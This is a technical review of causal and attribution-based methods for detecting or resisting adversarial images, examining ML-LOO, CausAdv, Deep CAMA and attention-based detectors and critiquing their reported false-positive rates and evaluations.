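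Attackers can also target the attributions directly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that tiny changes to an image can greatly alter the map of influential pixels without changing the label, including when the map is computed with Integrated Gradients. Jha and colleagues cite this work and concede that the classifier and the attribution check "can be independently attacked", but they argue that an attacker would have to defeat both at once and that current attacks fail to do so. However, those attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, not to keep the wrong label after masking, so their failure is weak evidence that the check would stop an attacker who knew about it.

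### Leaving out one pixel at a time

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, a different team from the one behind the autoencoder study, measured the effect of each pixel by removing it. Their leave-one-out attribution is the drop in the probability of the predicted label c when pixel i becomes zero:

φᵢ(x) = f(x)₍c₎ − f(x with xᵢ = 0)₍c₎

Apart from its sign, a pixel's leave-one-out score is the individual causal effect of do(xᵢ = 0), whereas Integrated Gradients infers the pixel's influence from gradients. Yang, Chen and colleagues tried several attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, and found that leave-one-out gave the best detection on all their datasets. It is slow, though, because a CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so the classifier has to run 3,072 extra times for each image. They suggest testing only a random sample of pixels.

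Yang, Chen and colleagues' detection score measures how unequal the pixels' effects are, regardless of which pixels matter. They sort the attributions and take the interquartile range, the distance between the value a quarter of the way up the list and the value three quarters of the way up. Adversarial images usually have a wider range than clean ones. The researchers suspect that attacks push images into an unstable region, where small changes to single pixels have larger effects.

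An attacker can avoid that region by altering the image further until the classifier is very confident of the wrong label, and the simple score then fails. ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out) therefore also measures how each pixel affects neurons in the middle of the network, which may still show signs of uncertainty. A logistic regression combines the ranges from all these neurons into one score. Unlike the masking check of Jha and colleagues, ML-LOO has to learn from examples, here 1,000 adversarial images from each attack and the 1,000 clean images they came from.

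On CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet, ML-LOO detected 98% of C&W and PGD images and 99% of FGSM images at a false positive rate of 5%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 86% of C&W images, 96% of PGD images and 82% of FGSM images. These results are much better than the masking check's, but the images were smaller and the detector had been trained on the same attacks. For two other combinations of dataset and network, it detected only 33% of C&W images at a false positive rate of 1%.

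ML-LOO's performance depended heavily on its training examples. After training on C&W images alone, it caught 96% of DeepFool images but just 14% of FGSM images, at a 5% false positive rate. The attacker's choice of confidence also mattered. When the C&W images varied in how confidently the network mislabelled them, ML-LOO caught 42% at the same false positive rate, even though its training images varied in the same way. Three earlier detectors caught at most 17%.

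Yang, Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the detector and all its weights. They added a penalty for suspicious scores to the C&W objective and set the detector's threshold to give 5% false positives.

| Detector | Attacks that fooled classifier and detector | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation, output layer only | 93% | 0.43 |
| ML-LOO with standard deviation | 52% | 1.23 |
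| ML-LOO with interquartile range | 36% | 1.07 |

Using several layers clearly made the attack harder, but the 36% figure probably overstates how well the defence works. Yang, Chen and colleagues regarded the interquartile range as non-differentiable, so they had the attacker reduce the standard deviation instead. An attack that follows the gradient of a substitute score may miss inputs that would beat the real one. The changes to the images also remained small. A distance of 1.07, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 5 of 255 brightness levels.

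### Removing whole regions

A network still processes blacked-out pixels and may treat them as part of the picture. Ren, Wang and He (2022) avoided this problem in *Towards Interpretable Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Causal Inference* by using a vision transformer. Unlike a convolutional network, which needs a complete rectangle, a vision transformer divides an image into patches and accepts any number of them, so a defender can leave a region out altogether.

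Ren, Wang and He start from a causal graph, which MindSpore's *论文精讲* (2022), a Chinese-language account of the work, describes in detail. The attack method and the regions of the original image influence the regions of the adversarial image, which influence the output. The original image has two hidden causes, one related to the correct label and one unrelated to it, such as the background. These hidden causes are confounders, so observing which regions and outputs occur together would not reveal a region's effect on the output. Ren, Wang and He therefore remove one region and compare the new output with the old one.

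The defender barely needs the graph for this last step. They can rerun the network with a region masked, and the change in output is that region's effect for this image, however the image was produced. Jha and colleagues measure the effect of their masks in the same way, without drawing a graph.

Adversarial images had fewer regions that supported the predicted label than clean images did. Neighbouring regions also often had opposite effects, one strengthening the label and the next weakening it. The supporting regions usually lay where the picture already had a lot of texture, which suggests that attacks modify existing content more than they add to empty background.

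Their detector is based on the first observation. It divides the regions into a few groups, classifies each group separately and rejects the image if the results differ clearly from the result for the whole image. If only a few regions support a wrong label, most groups will not contain enough of them to reproduce it. For patch attacks, the groups can instead vote on the label, which aims to recover the right one. Neither method needs an extra model or training, and Ren, Wang and He report that both outperform earlier defences under various attacks. Small objects are likely to cause false alarms, since a clean photograph of a distant bird also has only a few regions that support its label.

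### Averaging the uncertainty under a sliding mask

A defender can also skip the search for influential pixels and cover every part of the image in turn. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, moved a dark square across CIFAR-10 images and recorded how uncertain the classifier was at each position. Their score is the average entropy of its output probabilities:

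H = (1/n) · Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ )

Here n is the number of mask positions and pᵢⱼ is the probability of label j when the mask is at position i. With ten labels, the score runs from 0, when every prediction gives one label 100%, to 3.32 bits, when every prediction gives all labels equal probability. The default detector flags an image whose score is above 0.1. This limit is strict, because a classifier that gave one label 98.7% and another 1.3% at every position would reach it.

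The score measures how uncertain the classifier is at each mask position, although Li and colleagues present it as a measure of how much the prediction fluctuates under the mask. If the classifier labels an image "cat" with complete certainty at half the positions and "dog" with complete certainty at the other half, the entropy is zero at every position, so the score is zero even though the label is very unstable. An image that gets 50% "cat" and 50% "dog" at every position scores 1 bit, even though the prediction never changes.

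For a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy and a mask of 7 by 7 pixels, the precision and detection rates that Li and colleagues report imply these false positive rates:

| Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map attack | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and kept the best result, while a defender has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack will come. The weak results for PGD and BIM fit what the score measures. Both are iterative attacks, which can leave the classifier quite sure of the wrong label, so covering a small square often makes little difference.

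Detection also worsened with less accurate classifiers. For a ResNet-18 with 80.8% accuracy, the share of correct decisions about PGD and clean images fell from 76% to 62%. Li and colleagues explain that a weaker classifier is less confident on clean images too, so the two groups overlap more. Much of the signal may therefore be ordinary confidence, which a single run on the unmasked image would also give. They do not compare their score with that simpler one or test an informed attacker.

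They compare the detector's 76% on PGD attacks with about 47% for adversarial training, which trains networks on attacked images. But the 47% is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the network classifies correctly, whereas the 76% is the share of all images, clean and attacked, that the detector labels correctly as one or the other. Random guessing would score 50% on the detector's task.

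## CausAdv: removing the filters of a network one at a time

The masking methods damage the image and leave the classifier alone. CausAdv, the method that Debbi proposed, keeps the image intact and removes parts of the classifier one at a time, to find out which of them the predicted label depends on. An attack should reach its wrong label through different parts of the network than an ordinary picture with that label would. (CausalAdv, a training method with a similar name, is unrelated.)

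Debbi published CausAdv in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. It works on a trained convolutional network without retraining it. It also does not learn from examples of attacks, an advantage over ML-LOO, which did badly on attacks missing from its training examples.

### Counterfactual information

Filters in a network's early layers respond to edges and colours, and those in the last convolutional layer to more complex things, such as parts of an object. CausAdv examines only this last layer, which has 512 filters in VGG16, the network that Debbi tested. It removes each filter in turn and computes the filter's counterfactual information:

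CI = P − P′

P is the probability of the predicted label with all filters in place, and P′ is its probability with one filter removed. If the network labels a photograph "arctic fox" with probability 0.80, and removing a filter lowers this to 0.74, the filter's CI is 0.06. Debbi calls filters with a positive CI causal and all others non-causal. A negative CI means the filter supported some other label, so removing it raises the probability of the predicted one.

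Each image gets a CI vector with one number per filter. The layers up to the last convolutional one need to run only once, because removing a filter affects only what comes after it. CausAdv therefore takes much less computation than removing pixels, which requires running the whole network on every altered image.

Debbi says CausAdv differs from other causal defences because it relies on counterfactuals rather than interventions. This distinction doesn't affect the value of CI. A trained network normally runs without random noise, so removing the filter and running the network again on the same image gives the counterfactual value of P. Apart from its sign, CI is the individual causal effect of do(filter = 0).

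Removing one filter at a time can miss redundant causes. In a vote that ends 11 to 0, changing any single vote makes no difference, so by this test no voter caused the result. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which Debbi builds on, a vote can also count as a cause if it would have been decisive had some of the others gone differently. CausAdv leaves all the other filters unchanged, so several filters that respond to the same object can each have a CI near zero, even if removing all of them would change the label.

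An earlier method by the same researcher, Debbi, came closer to the full definition. *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks* weighted filters by their responsibility and blame to locate the parts of an image behind a decision and to prune unimportant filters. Responsibility gives partial credit to a cause that would be decisive only after other things had changed. CausAdv gives no such credit, which matters for its best result.

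### Prototypes and the four rules

CausAdv needs a reference for what the network normally relies on. For each label it takes a prototype, which is the image in the dataset that the network assigns to that label with the highest confidence, and computes its CI vector. If an attack has turned a panda into a "gibbon", CausAdv compares the image with the gibbon prototype. Debbi proposes four rules for flagging an image:

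- Few causal filters: no filter, or only a very small number, has a positive CI.
- Low correlation: the image's CI vector does not resemble the prototype's. On CIFAR-10 the Pearson correlation has to reach 0.5. On ImageNet, CausAdv compares the image with the prototypes of all 1,000 labels, and the predicted label has to be among the five that correlate best.
- Few zero filters: too few filters have a CI of zero. The limit for CIFAR-10 is 100. The reasoning is that an attack puts to use filters that normally play no part in the decision.
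- Few shared filters: the image's n most important filters are not among the m most important ones of the prototype. Debbi tried 3 among 10, 5 among 20 and 10 among 30.

The printed formula for the last rule has its condition reversed. It flags an image if the two sets of filters overlap, and the sentence after the formula repeats the error. The explanation that follows and Debbi's reading of the results both require flagging an image if the sets do not overlap. A program that followed the printed formula would flag the images that most resemble their prototypes.

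The first and third rules also test for opposite patterns. An image whose 512 filters all have a CI of zero fails the first rule but easily passes the third, while an image in which nearly all filters have a small positive CI does the reverse. Attacks therefore don't produce one consistent pattern in the CI vector, and a defender has to know which pattern to expect on each dataset.

### Results for the correlation rule

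The larger tests used 6,000 ImageNet photographs, six for each label, with an attack budget of 8 of 255 brightness levels. For CIFAR-10, Debbi used all 10,000 test images, a budget of 24 levels and a modified VGG16 with an accuracy of 93.15%. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, BIM, C&W (on ImageNet) and Square, which searches by changing the image at random and needs no gradients. Targeted attacks try to produce a particular wrong label, and untargeted attacks any wrong label.

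The correlation rule flagged all BIM images on ImageNet, 91.4% of targeted FGSM images and 85.8% of targeted PGD images. Debbi's tables give the number of images that pass the rule. The table below shows the share flagged, calculated from those numbers, and each attack's success rate.

| Images | ImageNet: attack succeeded | ImageNet: flagged | CIFAR-10: attack succeeded | CIFAR-10: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
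| Clean | – | 29.8% | – | 10.1% |
| FGSM, targeted | 91.4% | 91.4% | 9.8% | 84.6% |
| PGD, targeted | 92.6% | 85.8% | 7.1% | 86.3% |
| BIM, targeted | 93.2% | 100% | 6.1% | 88.4% |
| C&W, targeted | 33.3% | 66.1% | – | – |
| FGSM, untargeted | 93.6% | 81.7% | 66.2% | 87.4% |
| PGD, untargeted | 89.5% | 82.8% | 10.5% | 69.7% |
| BIM, untargeted | 96.4% | 100% | 10.5% | 84.1% |
| C&W, untargeted | 36.2% | 68.3% | – | – |
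| Square | 57.5% | 66.0% | 35.5% | 79.3% |

Even for Square and C&W, the rule flags more than twice as many altered images as clean ones. But Debbi's comparison with other defences gives different figures for these two attacks. For FGSM, PGD and BIM, the detection rate in that comparison is the share of images that fail the rule. For C&W, it is the share that pass, 33.9% for targeted and 31.7% for untargeted attacks. Counting the images that fail, as for the other three attacks, gives 66.1% and 68.3%, so CausAdv did better against C&W than Debbi reports. The rate given for Square also differs from the 66.0% that its count implies.

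### False alarms on clean images

Debbi reports that 4,211 of the 6,000 clean ImageNet photographs pass the correlation rule and takes this as proof that the measure is useful. The rule flags the other 1,789, a false positive rate of 29.8% that the paper does not state.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial and all the attacks are targeted FGSM. Among 100,000 inputs, the rule would flag 91 of the 100 attacks and about 29,800 clean images. Only about 0.3% of the flagged inputs would be adversarial, roughly three times the 0.1% share among all inputs. Catching every attack, as the rule does with BIM, would barely raise that share, because almost all the flagged inputs are clean.

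The 29.8% may be somewhat too high for the rule as defined. The rule uses the label that the network predicts, but Debbi describes the 4,211 as images whose true label was among the five best matches. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, give the accuracy of VGG16 on ImageNet as 70.5%, which is very close to the 70.2% of clean images that pass. If the count used true labels, many of the 1,789 images that failed could be photographs that the network misclassified, and some of those might pass when compared with the prototype of the predicted label. A recount with predicted labels would show whether the figure is too high.

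The rule about shared filters has a worse problem, because it also flags most clean images. Depending on n and m, it flags 98% to nearly 100% of FGSM and PGD images and 84% to 88% of Square images, but also 72% to 77% of clean ones, so an alarm is very weak evidence of an attack. In a smaller test with 300 photographs, Debbi stressed that 128 clean images shared their ten most important filters with the prototype, against only 12 adversarial ones. Those are the images that pass, so the rule flags 57% of clean images and 96% of adversarial ones.

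On CIFAR-10 the false positive rates are lower, at 10.1% for the correlation rule and 10.0% for the zero-filter rule. The zero-filter rule flags 80% to 90% of FGSM and BIM images and 84% of targeted PGD images, but only 46% of Square images and 30% of untargeted PGD images. Debbi did not find this rule useful on ImageNet, where clean and adversarial images both have many zero filters.

Debbi suggests that if one rule misses an attack, another may catch it. But if any one rule can trigger an alarm, the detector also produces every rule's false alarms. Together, the correlation and zero-filter rules would flag between 10% and 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images, depending on how often they flag the same ones. On ImageNet, adding the shared-filter rule would bring the false-alarm rate to at least 72%.

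### Attacks that failed and defences with a different aim

Debbi's counts include altered images that kept their correct label and so are not adversarial inputs. Untargeted C&W fooled the network on 2,174 ImageNet photographs, but the correlation rule flagged 4,098, so at least 1,924 of the flagged images had not fooled the network. On CIFAR-10, untargeted BIM succeeded on 1,049 images and the rule flagged 8,414, so at least 7,365 of the flagged images were not adversarial inputs.

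These detection rates mostly measure how the rule reacts to altered pixels, although a defender may well want to know about failed attempts. A budget of 24 levels allows visible changes, so testing the rule on random noise of the same size would show whether it responds to attacks or to any visible disturbance.

The low success rates also cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 attacks. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled the network on 66% of the images, while BIM and PGD, which take many, fooled it on only 10.5%. Debbi considers CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet photographs, but that would not explain why the single-step attack succeeded more often. Even without an attack, a network with 93.15% accuracy mislabels about 685 of the 10,000 images, and the 1,049 successes behind the 10.5% figure may include these. By the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend, such a result points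 to a badly configured attack or misleading gradients. The detection rates for BIM and PGD on CIFAR-10 therefore mean little until someone repeats the attacks.

The comparison with other defences is also flawed, because it measures how often a defence restores an image's correct label, whereas CausAdv only flags images. Using 300 ImageNet photographs, Debbi tested three defences from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. Feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels, restored the correct label to at most 1 of 300 adversarial images for any attack. Gaussian data augmentation, which adds random noise, restored at most 6, and spatial smoothing, a kind of blurring, at most 22. Debbi takes these results as a sign of how hard the images are to defend against, but CausAdv would restore none.

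Feature squeezing was designed as a detector. It compares the network's predictions before and after squeezing and flags the image if they differ too much, as Debbi explains when describing earlier work. A fair comparison would have used this detection score and included its false positive rate on the same clean photographs.

Some of the defences may not have been switched on. According to the documentation for Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor* module, Gaussian augmentation and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, act by default only during training, so they don't alter the images that a trained network classifies. Feature squeezing defaults to 8 bits per colour, the precision of an ordinary image file, so it changes very little. In Debbi's larger comparison, five of the figures for CutMix equal 100% minus the success rate of the attack,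 as would be expected if the defence left every image unchanged.

### Why BIM leaves every filter at zero

On ImageNet, Debbi found that every filter had a CI of zero for BIM images, which explains the perfect result against BIM. Such an image has no causal filters, so the first rule flags it. It also fails the correlation rule, but only by convention, because the Pearson correlation of a list of identical numbers is undefined.

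Taken literally, the zeros mean that no single filter in the last layer makes any difference to the label. A likely explanation, which Debbi does not test, is that the network is so certain of the wrong label that its probability cannot visibly fall. The network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function. With only two labels, the probability of the leading one depends on its lead m, the difference between the two logits:

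P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Suppose that removing a certain filter always reduces the lead by 2.

| Lead before removal | P | P′ | CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.9526 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99966 | 0.0003 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.999999985 | 0.00000001 |

The filter contributes the same amount to the lead in every row, but its CI shrinks almost to zero. In the last row, 32-bit arithmetic rounds both probabilities to exactly 1, so the CI becomes zero. As in the 11-to-0 vote, each filter supports the label, but the others are more than enough to decide it.

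Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) proved in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* that once the top probability has rounded to 1, increasing that label's logit further doesn't change the probability. They also showed that attacks reach this point easily. An iterative attack made a network classify a photograph of an arctic fox as a "radio" with a confidence of 1, and the logit for "radio" reached about 100, 500 and 4,000 in three versions of the image. On real photographs from the ImageNet validation set, the same network's highest logit was about 52 for any label and about 23 for "radio".

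BIM saturates the probability quickly. When Ozbulak and colleagues ran it for 100 steps to make 1,000 adversarial images for ResNet-50, the average confidence jumped to 100% after a couple of steps, while the logits kept rising. In the 2018 experiments, a similar attack had the same effect on VGG16, the architecture that Debbi used. But those experiments limited the change only by requiring valid pixel values, so they do not show how large the logits become with a budget of 8 levels.

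Saturation would also explain why PGD behaves differently. At a budget of 8, PGD images still have causal filters. Debbi reports that at 16, nearly all their CI values drop to zero, as with BIM, and the first rule catches every image. A larger budget lets an attack make the network more certain than the attack requires, which makes the attack easier to detect.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes the library's BIM as its PGD without the random start. This difference alone is unlikely to determine whether all 512 filters have an effect. Different step sizes or numbers of steps are a more plausible reason, and if so, the 100% for BIM depends on the attack's settings.

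Two of Debbi's findings fit the explanation less well. The first is that every prototype had at least one filter with a positive CI, both for the 1,000 ImageNet labels and for the 10 in CIFAR-10. The prototypes are the clean images the network classifies most confidently, so ordinary high confidence does not produce the zeros. The explanation therefore holds only if BIM pushes the network's confidence well above its level on clean images, as in the arctic fox example. The finding also means that the first rule may cause few false alarms, which would make it the most useful of the four against attacks much stronger than necessary. But 1,000 hand-picked images without an alarm are not enough to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 1,000.

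The other finding, that all of the BIM images have zero CI, is harder to explain because Debbi also reports that untargeted BIM failed on 216 of the 6,000 photographs. The attack tries to lower the probability of the correct label, so when it fails, it should still leave the network less certain of that label, not completely certain. An error in how the program created or stored the BIM images could produce zeros for all 6,000, whether or not the attack succeeded, and the published figures are not enough to rule this out.

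Repeating the measurement with logits would test this explanation. If saturation is the cause, removing filters should reduce the wrong label's logit lead in BIM images even though its probability stays at 1. If the lead does not change either, the cause is something else. A second test could use C&W, which has a confidence setting, κ. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the attack counts as successful only when the wrong label's logit exceeds all others by at least κ. Raising κ from 0 to 40, with no other change to the attack, should turn the CI values from nonzero to zero.

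If the zeros do come from saturation, the first rule measures overconfidence, which a defender could measure without removing any filters. Ozbulak and colleagues flag an image if its top logit is far above the usual range for the predicted label. They set the threshold at the third quartile of the logits of training images plus k times the interquartile range. For VGG16, this wrongly flagged 0.03% of real photographs with k = 3 and none with k = 5. The check takes a single run of the network. Ozbulak and colleagues do not report what share of attacks it catches at a fixed budget, so its detection rate cannot yet be compared with CausAdv's.

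Confidence may also affect the FGSM results. Debbi notes that the network gave all the images from untargeted FGSM a very low probability. CI cannot exceed P, so a label with a probability of 0.05 has no filter with a CI above 0.05. The correlation rule ignores the overall size of the CI values, so a low P does not automatically lead to a flag. But a detector that looked only for unusually low or high confidence might catch many of the same FGSM and BIM images. PGD at a budget of 8 would be a better test of whether filter removal adds anything. Debbi concluded from the smaller test that these images escaped every rule, but in the larger test the correlation rule flagged 83% to 86% of them, along with 30% of the clean images.

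None of the attackers in these tests knew about CausAdv. An attacker could probably evade the first rule easily, by stopping BIM as soon as the label changes or running C&W with a small κ. Ozbulak and colleagues concede that their logit threshold is also easy to evade, by capping the logit during the attack, so they recommend it only as a first check that takes little computation before a more complex defence. The correlation and shared-filter rules would be harder to evade, because the attacker would have to imitate the prototype's CI vector.

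### Checking by eye

Debbi also turns the CI values into heatmaps, which show where the filters that matter most for the prototype respond in the new image. On clean photographs, the highlighted regions cover the parts of the object that define the label. On adversarial images, the maps have no recognisable meaning, because the picture does not contain the object that the label names.

The evidence for this is a set of selected examples, with no count of how often people judged the maps correctly. A person who looks at the map can usually also look at the picture, and can see without the map that a label is wrong, as when a fox is classified as a radio. The maps may be more useful for understanding false alarms. If the correlation rule flags a photograph but the highlighted region covers the right object, the problem is probably an atypical prototype.

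### Attention heads instead of filters

Vision transformers lack the kind of convolutional filters that CausAdv removes. Their closest equivalent is the attention head, which sets how much each image patch draws on every other patch. A defender could remove one head at a time and record the fall in probability, as CausAdv does with filters. Two later detectors for vision transformers observe the attention instead.

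*Protego* (2025) builds on the observation that transformers attend to different regions in adversarial images than in normal ones. It trains a detector on the token that the transformer uses for its prediction, a list of numbers that combines information from the whole image. The detector's AUROC was above 0.95 in every test against six attacks on three pretrained transformers. Unlike CausAdv, it needs adversarial examples for training, so, like ML-LOO, it could have trouble detecting attacks that were not in its training data.

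*DetectViT* (2026) deals with backdoors, where an attacker has tampered with the model in advance so that a trigger in an image produces the wrong output. It computes two scores from the attention weights of a normal run. The first measures how similar the heads' attention is, and the second measures how much the heads differ in how narrowly they focus. A conspicuous trigger draws all heads to the same place, which the first score detects. A faint trigger blended into the image draws only some of the heads, so the first score fails completely, but the second detects 96% of the triggered images at a false positive rate of 3%.

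Reading the attention weights adds almost no computation to the normal run, whereas removing heads would require another partial run for each one. *DetectViT*'s lower false positive rate matters more than this saved computation. If one in 1,000 inputs were an attack, about 3% of its alarms would be real, ten times the share for CausAdv's correlation rule on ImageNet, although the two methods deal with different kinds of attack.

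## Deep CAMA: a classifier that models the manipulation

CausAdv and the masking methods examine an already trained classifier for signs that an input has been tampered with. Deep CAMA (deep causal manipulation augmented model) instead includes a separate variable for any change an attacker or accident may have made to the image. Zhang and colleagues designed it to label altered images correctly rather than flag them, but the same variable could in principle be used to flag them too.

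### Which attacks count as valid

In deep CAMA's causal graph, an image X has three direct causes:

- the label Y, such as the digit that someone wrote
- the style Z, which covers causes that nobody can change from outside, such as the writer's hand
- the manipulation M, which someone can set, such as a shift, a rotation or added noise

Zhang and colleagues define a valid attack as an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged. If an attacker adds strokes that turn a three into an eight, Y has changed, and "eight" is now the correct answer. The attacker cannot change Z, by definition.

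Under do(M = m), the process that turns Y, Z and M into an image stays the same, so a classifier that has learned this process can keep using it after an attack, provided it can infer m. In the training data, M may depend on Y or share a cause with it, as paper colour and digit did in the two schools. Deep CAMA omits this link between M and Y because the intervention removes it.

### The model and the evidence lower bound

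With no arrows between the three causes, the joint probability splits into four factors:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) · p(z) · p(y) · p(x | y, z, m)

In the version for MNIST, z is a list of 64 numbers and m is a list of 32. Separate networks turn y, z and m into features, and a merging network generates an image from them.

Training should make the labelled images as probable as possible, but p(x, y) is a sum over every possible style, which no computer can work out exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a number that never exceeds log p(x, y). It relies on an inference network, q, which looks at an image and its label and proposes styles that could have produced it. For clean images, m is fixed at zero, written do(m = 0), which stands for "no manipulation":

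ELBO = average over z from q of [ log p(x | y, z, m = 0) + log p(y) + log p(z) − log q(z | x, y, m = 0) ]

The first term is high when the drawing resembles the image. The last two terms together lower the total when q relies on rare or very specific styles.

For example, suppose sevens come in two equally common styles, upright and slanted, and an image has a probability of 0.02 under the first and 0.18 under the second. Its probability given "seven" is the average, 0.10. Leaving p(y) aside, a q that assigns 50% to each style gives an ELBO of log 0.06. A q that assigns 90% to "slanted", the correct probability for this image, gives log 0.10, and the bound is exact. Training therefore improves the drawings and the proposed styles together.

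If the training set also contains manipulated images, another inference network estimates m from the image alone. Training this network requires knowing which images are clean, but not how the others were manipulated.

### One shifted seven

Suppose deep CAMA was trained only on clean, centred digits, and someone moves a handwritten seven several pixels up. With m = 0, the model can generate only centred digits, so it fits the shifted image poorly under all ten labels.

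Zhang and colleagues deal with this by fine-tuning the model at test time on unlabelled images with the same kind of shift. Since the labels are unknown, they raise a lower bound on the probability of the image under all labels together:

ELBO(x) = log Σ₍c₎ exp( ELBO(x, c) )

Fine-tuning changes only the network that estimates m and the one that turns m into features. The label, style and merging networks stay fixed. The fine-tuning data still includes labelled training images, so that the model still fits them. Ideally, the model learns a value of m that moves any digit up.

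The model now classifies the seven in four steps:

1. Estimate m from the image.
2. For each label from 0 to 9, propose several styles that fit the image, the label and m.
3. Compute how probable the image is for each label and style, given m.
4. Combine the results by Bayes' rule and choose the most probable label.

The last two steps amount to

p(y = c | x) ∝ average over z from q of [ p(x | c, z, m) · p(c) · p(z) / q(z | x, c, m) ]

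Dividing by q corrects for q's bias toward styles that suit the image. A raised seven should match the image better than a raised one or nine, so the model predicts "seven". The task is still anticausal, but the model solves it by computing from cause to effect.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with shifted digits and checked whether m had captured the shift. When they used the model to redraw shifted digits with do(m = 0), each digit kept its identity but moved back to the centre. The mathematics doesn't guarantee such a clean separation. The network that estimates m takes the whole image as input, so the 32 numbers in m could also store part of the digit's shape.

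### Results on shifts and attacks

When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary network with vertically shifted digits, it was worse at recognising horizontally shifted ones than a network trained only on clean digits. Fine-tuning Deep CAMA on horizontal shifts, by contrast, did not reduce its accuracy on vertical ones. When trained on clean digits alone, Deep CAMA did only slightly better than the ordinary network on vertical shifts, but fine-tuning on such shifts clearly improved it. About 100 unlabelled digits, 1% of the shifted test images, were enough for fine-tuning.

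Deep CAMA also withstood FGSM and PGD on MNIST much better than the ordinary network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points of accuracy without reducing accuracy on clean digits. But in these tests the model was fine-tuned on all the attacked test images, including those used to measure its accuracy. The attacks were also generated before fine-tuning, so they targeted the old weights. An attacker could compute new adversarial inputs for the updated model, but Zhang and colleagues do not report testing this.

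The natural-image experiments used only the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, because similar generative classifiers label fewer than half of the clean images correctly on all ten classes. Even with two classes, deep CAMA's clean accuracy was 88.85%, against 95.60% for an ordinary convolutional network. Deep CAMA was more robust than the convolutional network under FGSM and PGD, and fine-tuning mostly added 5 to 8 points. But PGD with a budget of 0.2, or 51 of 255 brightness levels, defeated even the fine-tuned model.

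### When the causal graph is partly wrong

Zhang and colleagues also built a version for tables of measurements, where the causal graph has more parts. In a medical example, Y could be a disease, A its risk factors, X its symptoms and C other conditions that cause the same symptoms. The model then predicts

p(y | a, x, c) ∝ p(y | a) · p(x | y, c)

This formula does not include how common the other conditions are. If C shifts and the symptoms change with it, the prediction should remain sound as long as the model has correctly learned how Y and C produce X. An ordinary network takes in all the measurements together and lacks this protection.

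They tested this on 1,000 synthetic cases with a known true graph. As the shift in C grew, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, while deep CAMA's was much less affected. They then gave deep CAMA a wrong graph in which some effects of Y appeared as members of C. This reduced its accuracy, but with only a few such errors it remained more robust than the ordinary network. In a harsher test, they swapped effects of Y with members of C. One swapped pair did little harm, but several made the model significantly less robust. Small errors in the graph are therefore tolerable, at least in this simulation, but nobody has a true graph for photographs to check for such errors.

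### Why FGSM and PGD do not fit the definition

FGSM and PGD follow a gradient that depends on the correct label and on the weights of the classifier under attack. The manipulation M therefore depends on the label Y, but deep CAMA treats M and Y as independent. Zhang and colleagues first describe adversarial attacks as one type of intervention on M. They later warn that FGSM and PGD may not be valid attacks in their sense, and in the conclusion they concede that their design "excludes gradient-based adversarial attacks".

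The causal argument therefore does not predict the gains against FGSM and PGD. They may come from deep CAMA being a generative classifier, one that obtains the label through Bayes' rule. Such a classifier might resist these attacks even without M. Zhang and colleagues compared deep CAMA with two other models that have hidden variables, but both of those predict the label directly from the image, so the comparison does not separate the effect of M from that of Bayes' rule.

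### Two possible alarms

Deep CAMA could flag an input using either of two scores. One would be −log p(x), which is high when no combination of label, style and manipulation makes the image likely. The other would be the distance of the estimated manipulation m from zero. Zhang and colleagues test neither score, so deep CAMA has no measured detection rate or false positive rate.

The second score is uninformative until the model has been trained or fine-tuned on manipulated images, because training on clean images with do(m = 0) never uses the network that estimates m. Even then, a harmless shift would move m away from zero just as a deliberate one would, and the model may well label the shifted image correctly.

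The two scores also conflict. Fine-tuning makes manipulated images more probable, so the better the model adapts to an attack, the less well −log p(x) detects it.

### Likelihood as an alarm on handwritten digits

Other researchers had already tested the first kind of score. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built generative classifiers without a manipulation variable and tried three detectors:

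- Marginal detection flags an image if −log p(x) is too high.
- Logit detection flags it if −log p(x, y) is too high for the predicted label y.
- Divergence detection flags it if the label probabilities differ too much from those that are usual for the predicted label.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma set the thresholds so that 5% of clean training images were falsely flagged. On MNIST, the first two detectors worked against FGSM and PGD at budgets of 0.3 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, where the changes are easy to see. On the airplanes and frogs, the same detectors failed at a budget of 0.1, even though the changes were visible and the attacks often succeeded. The researchers suspected that comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly for natural photographs. Logit detection improved considerably when they modelled the features of a pretrained network instead of the pixels.

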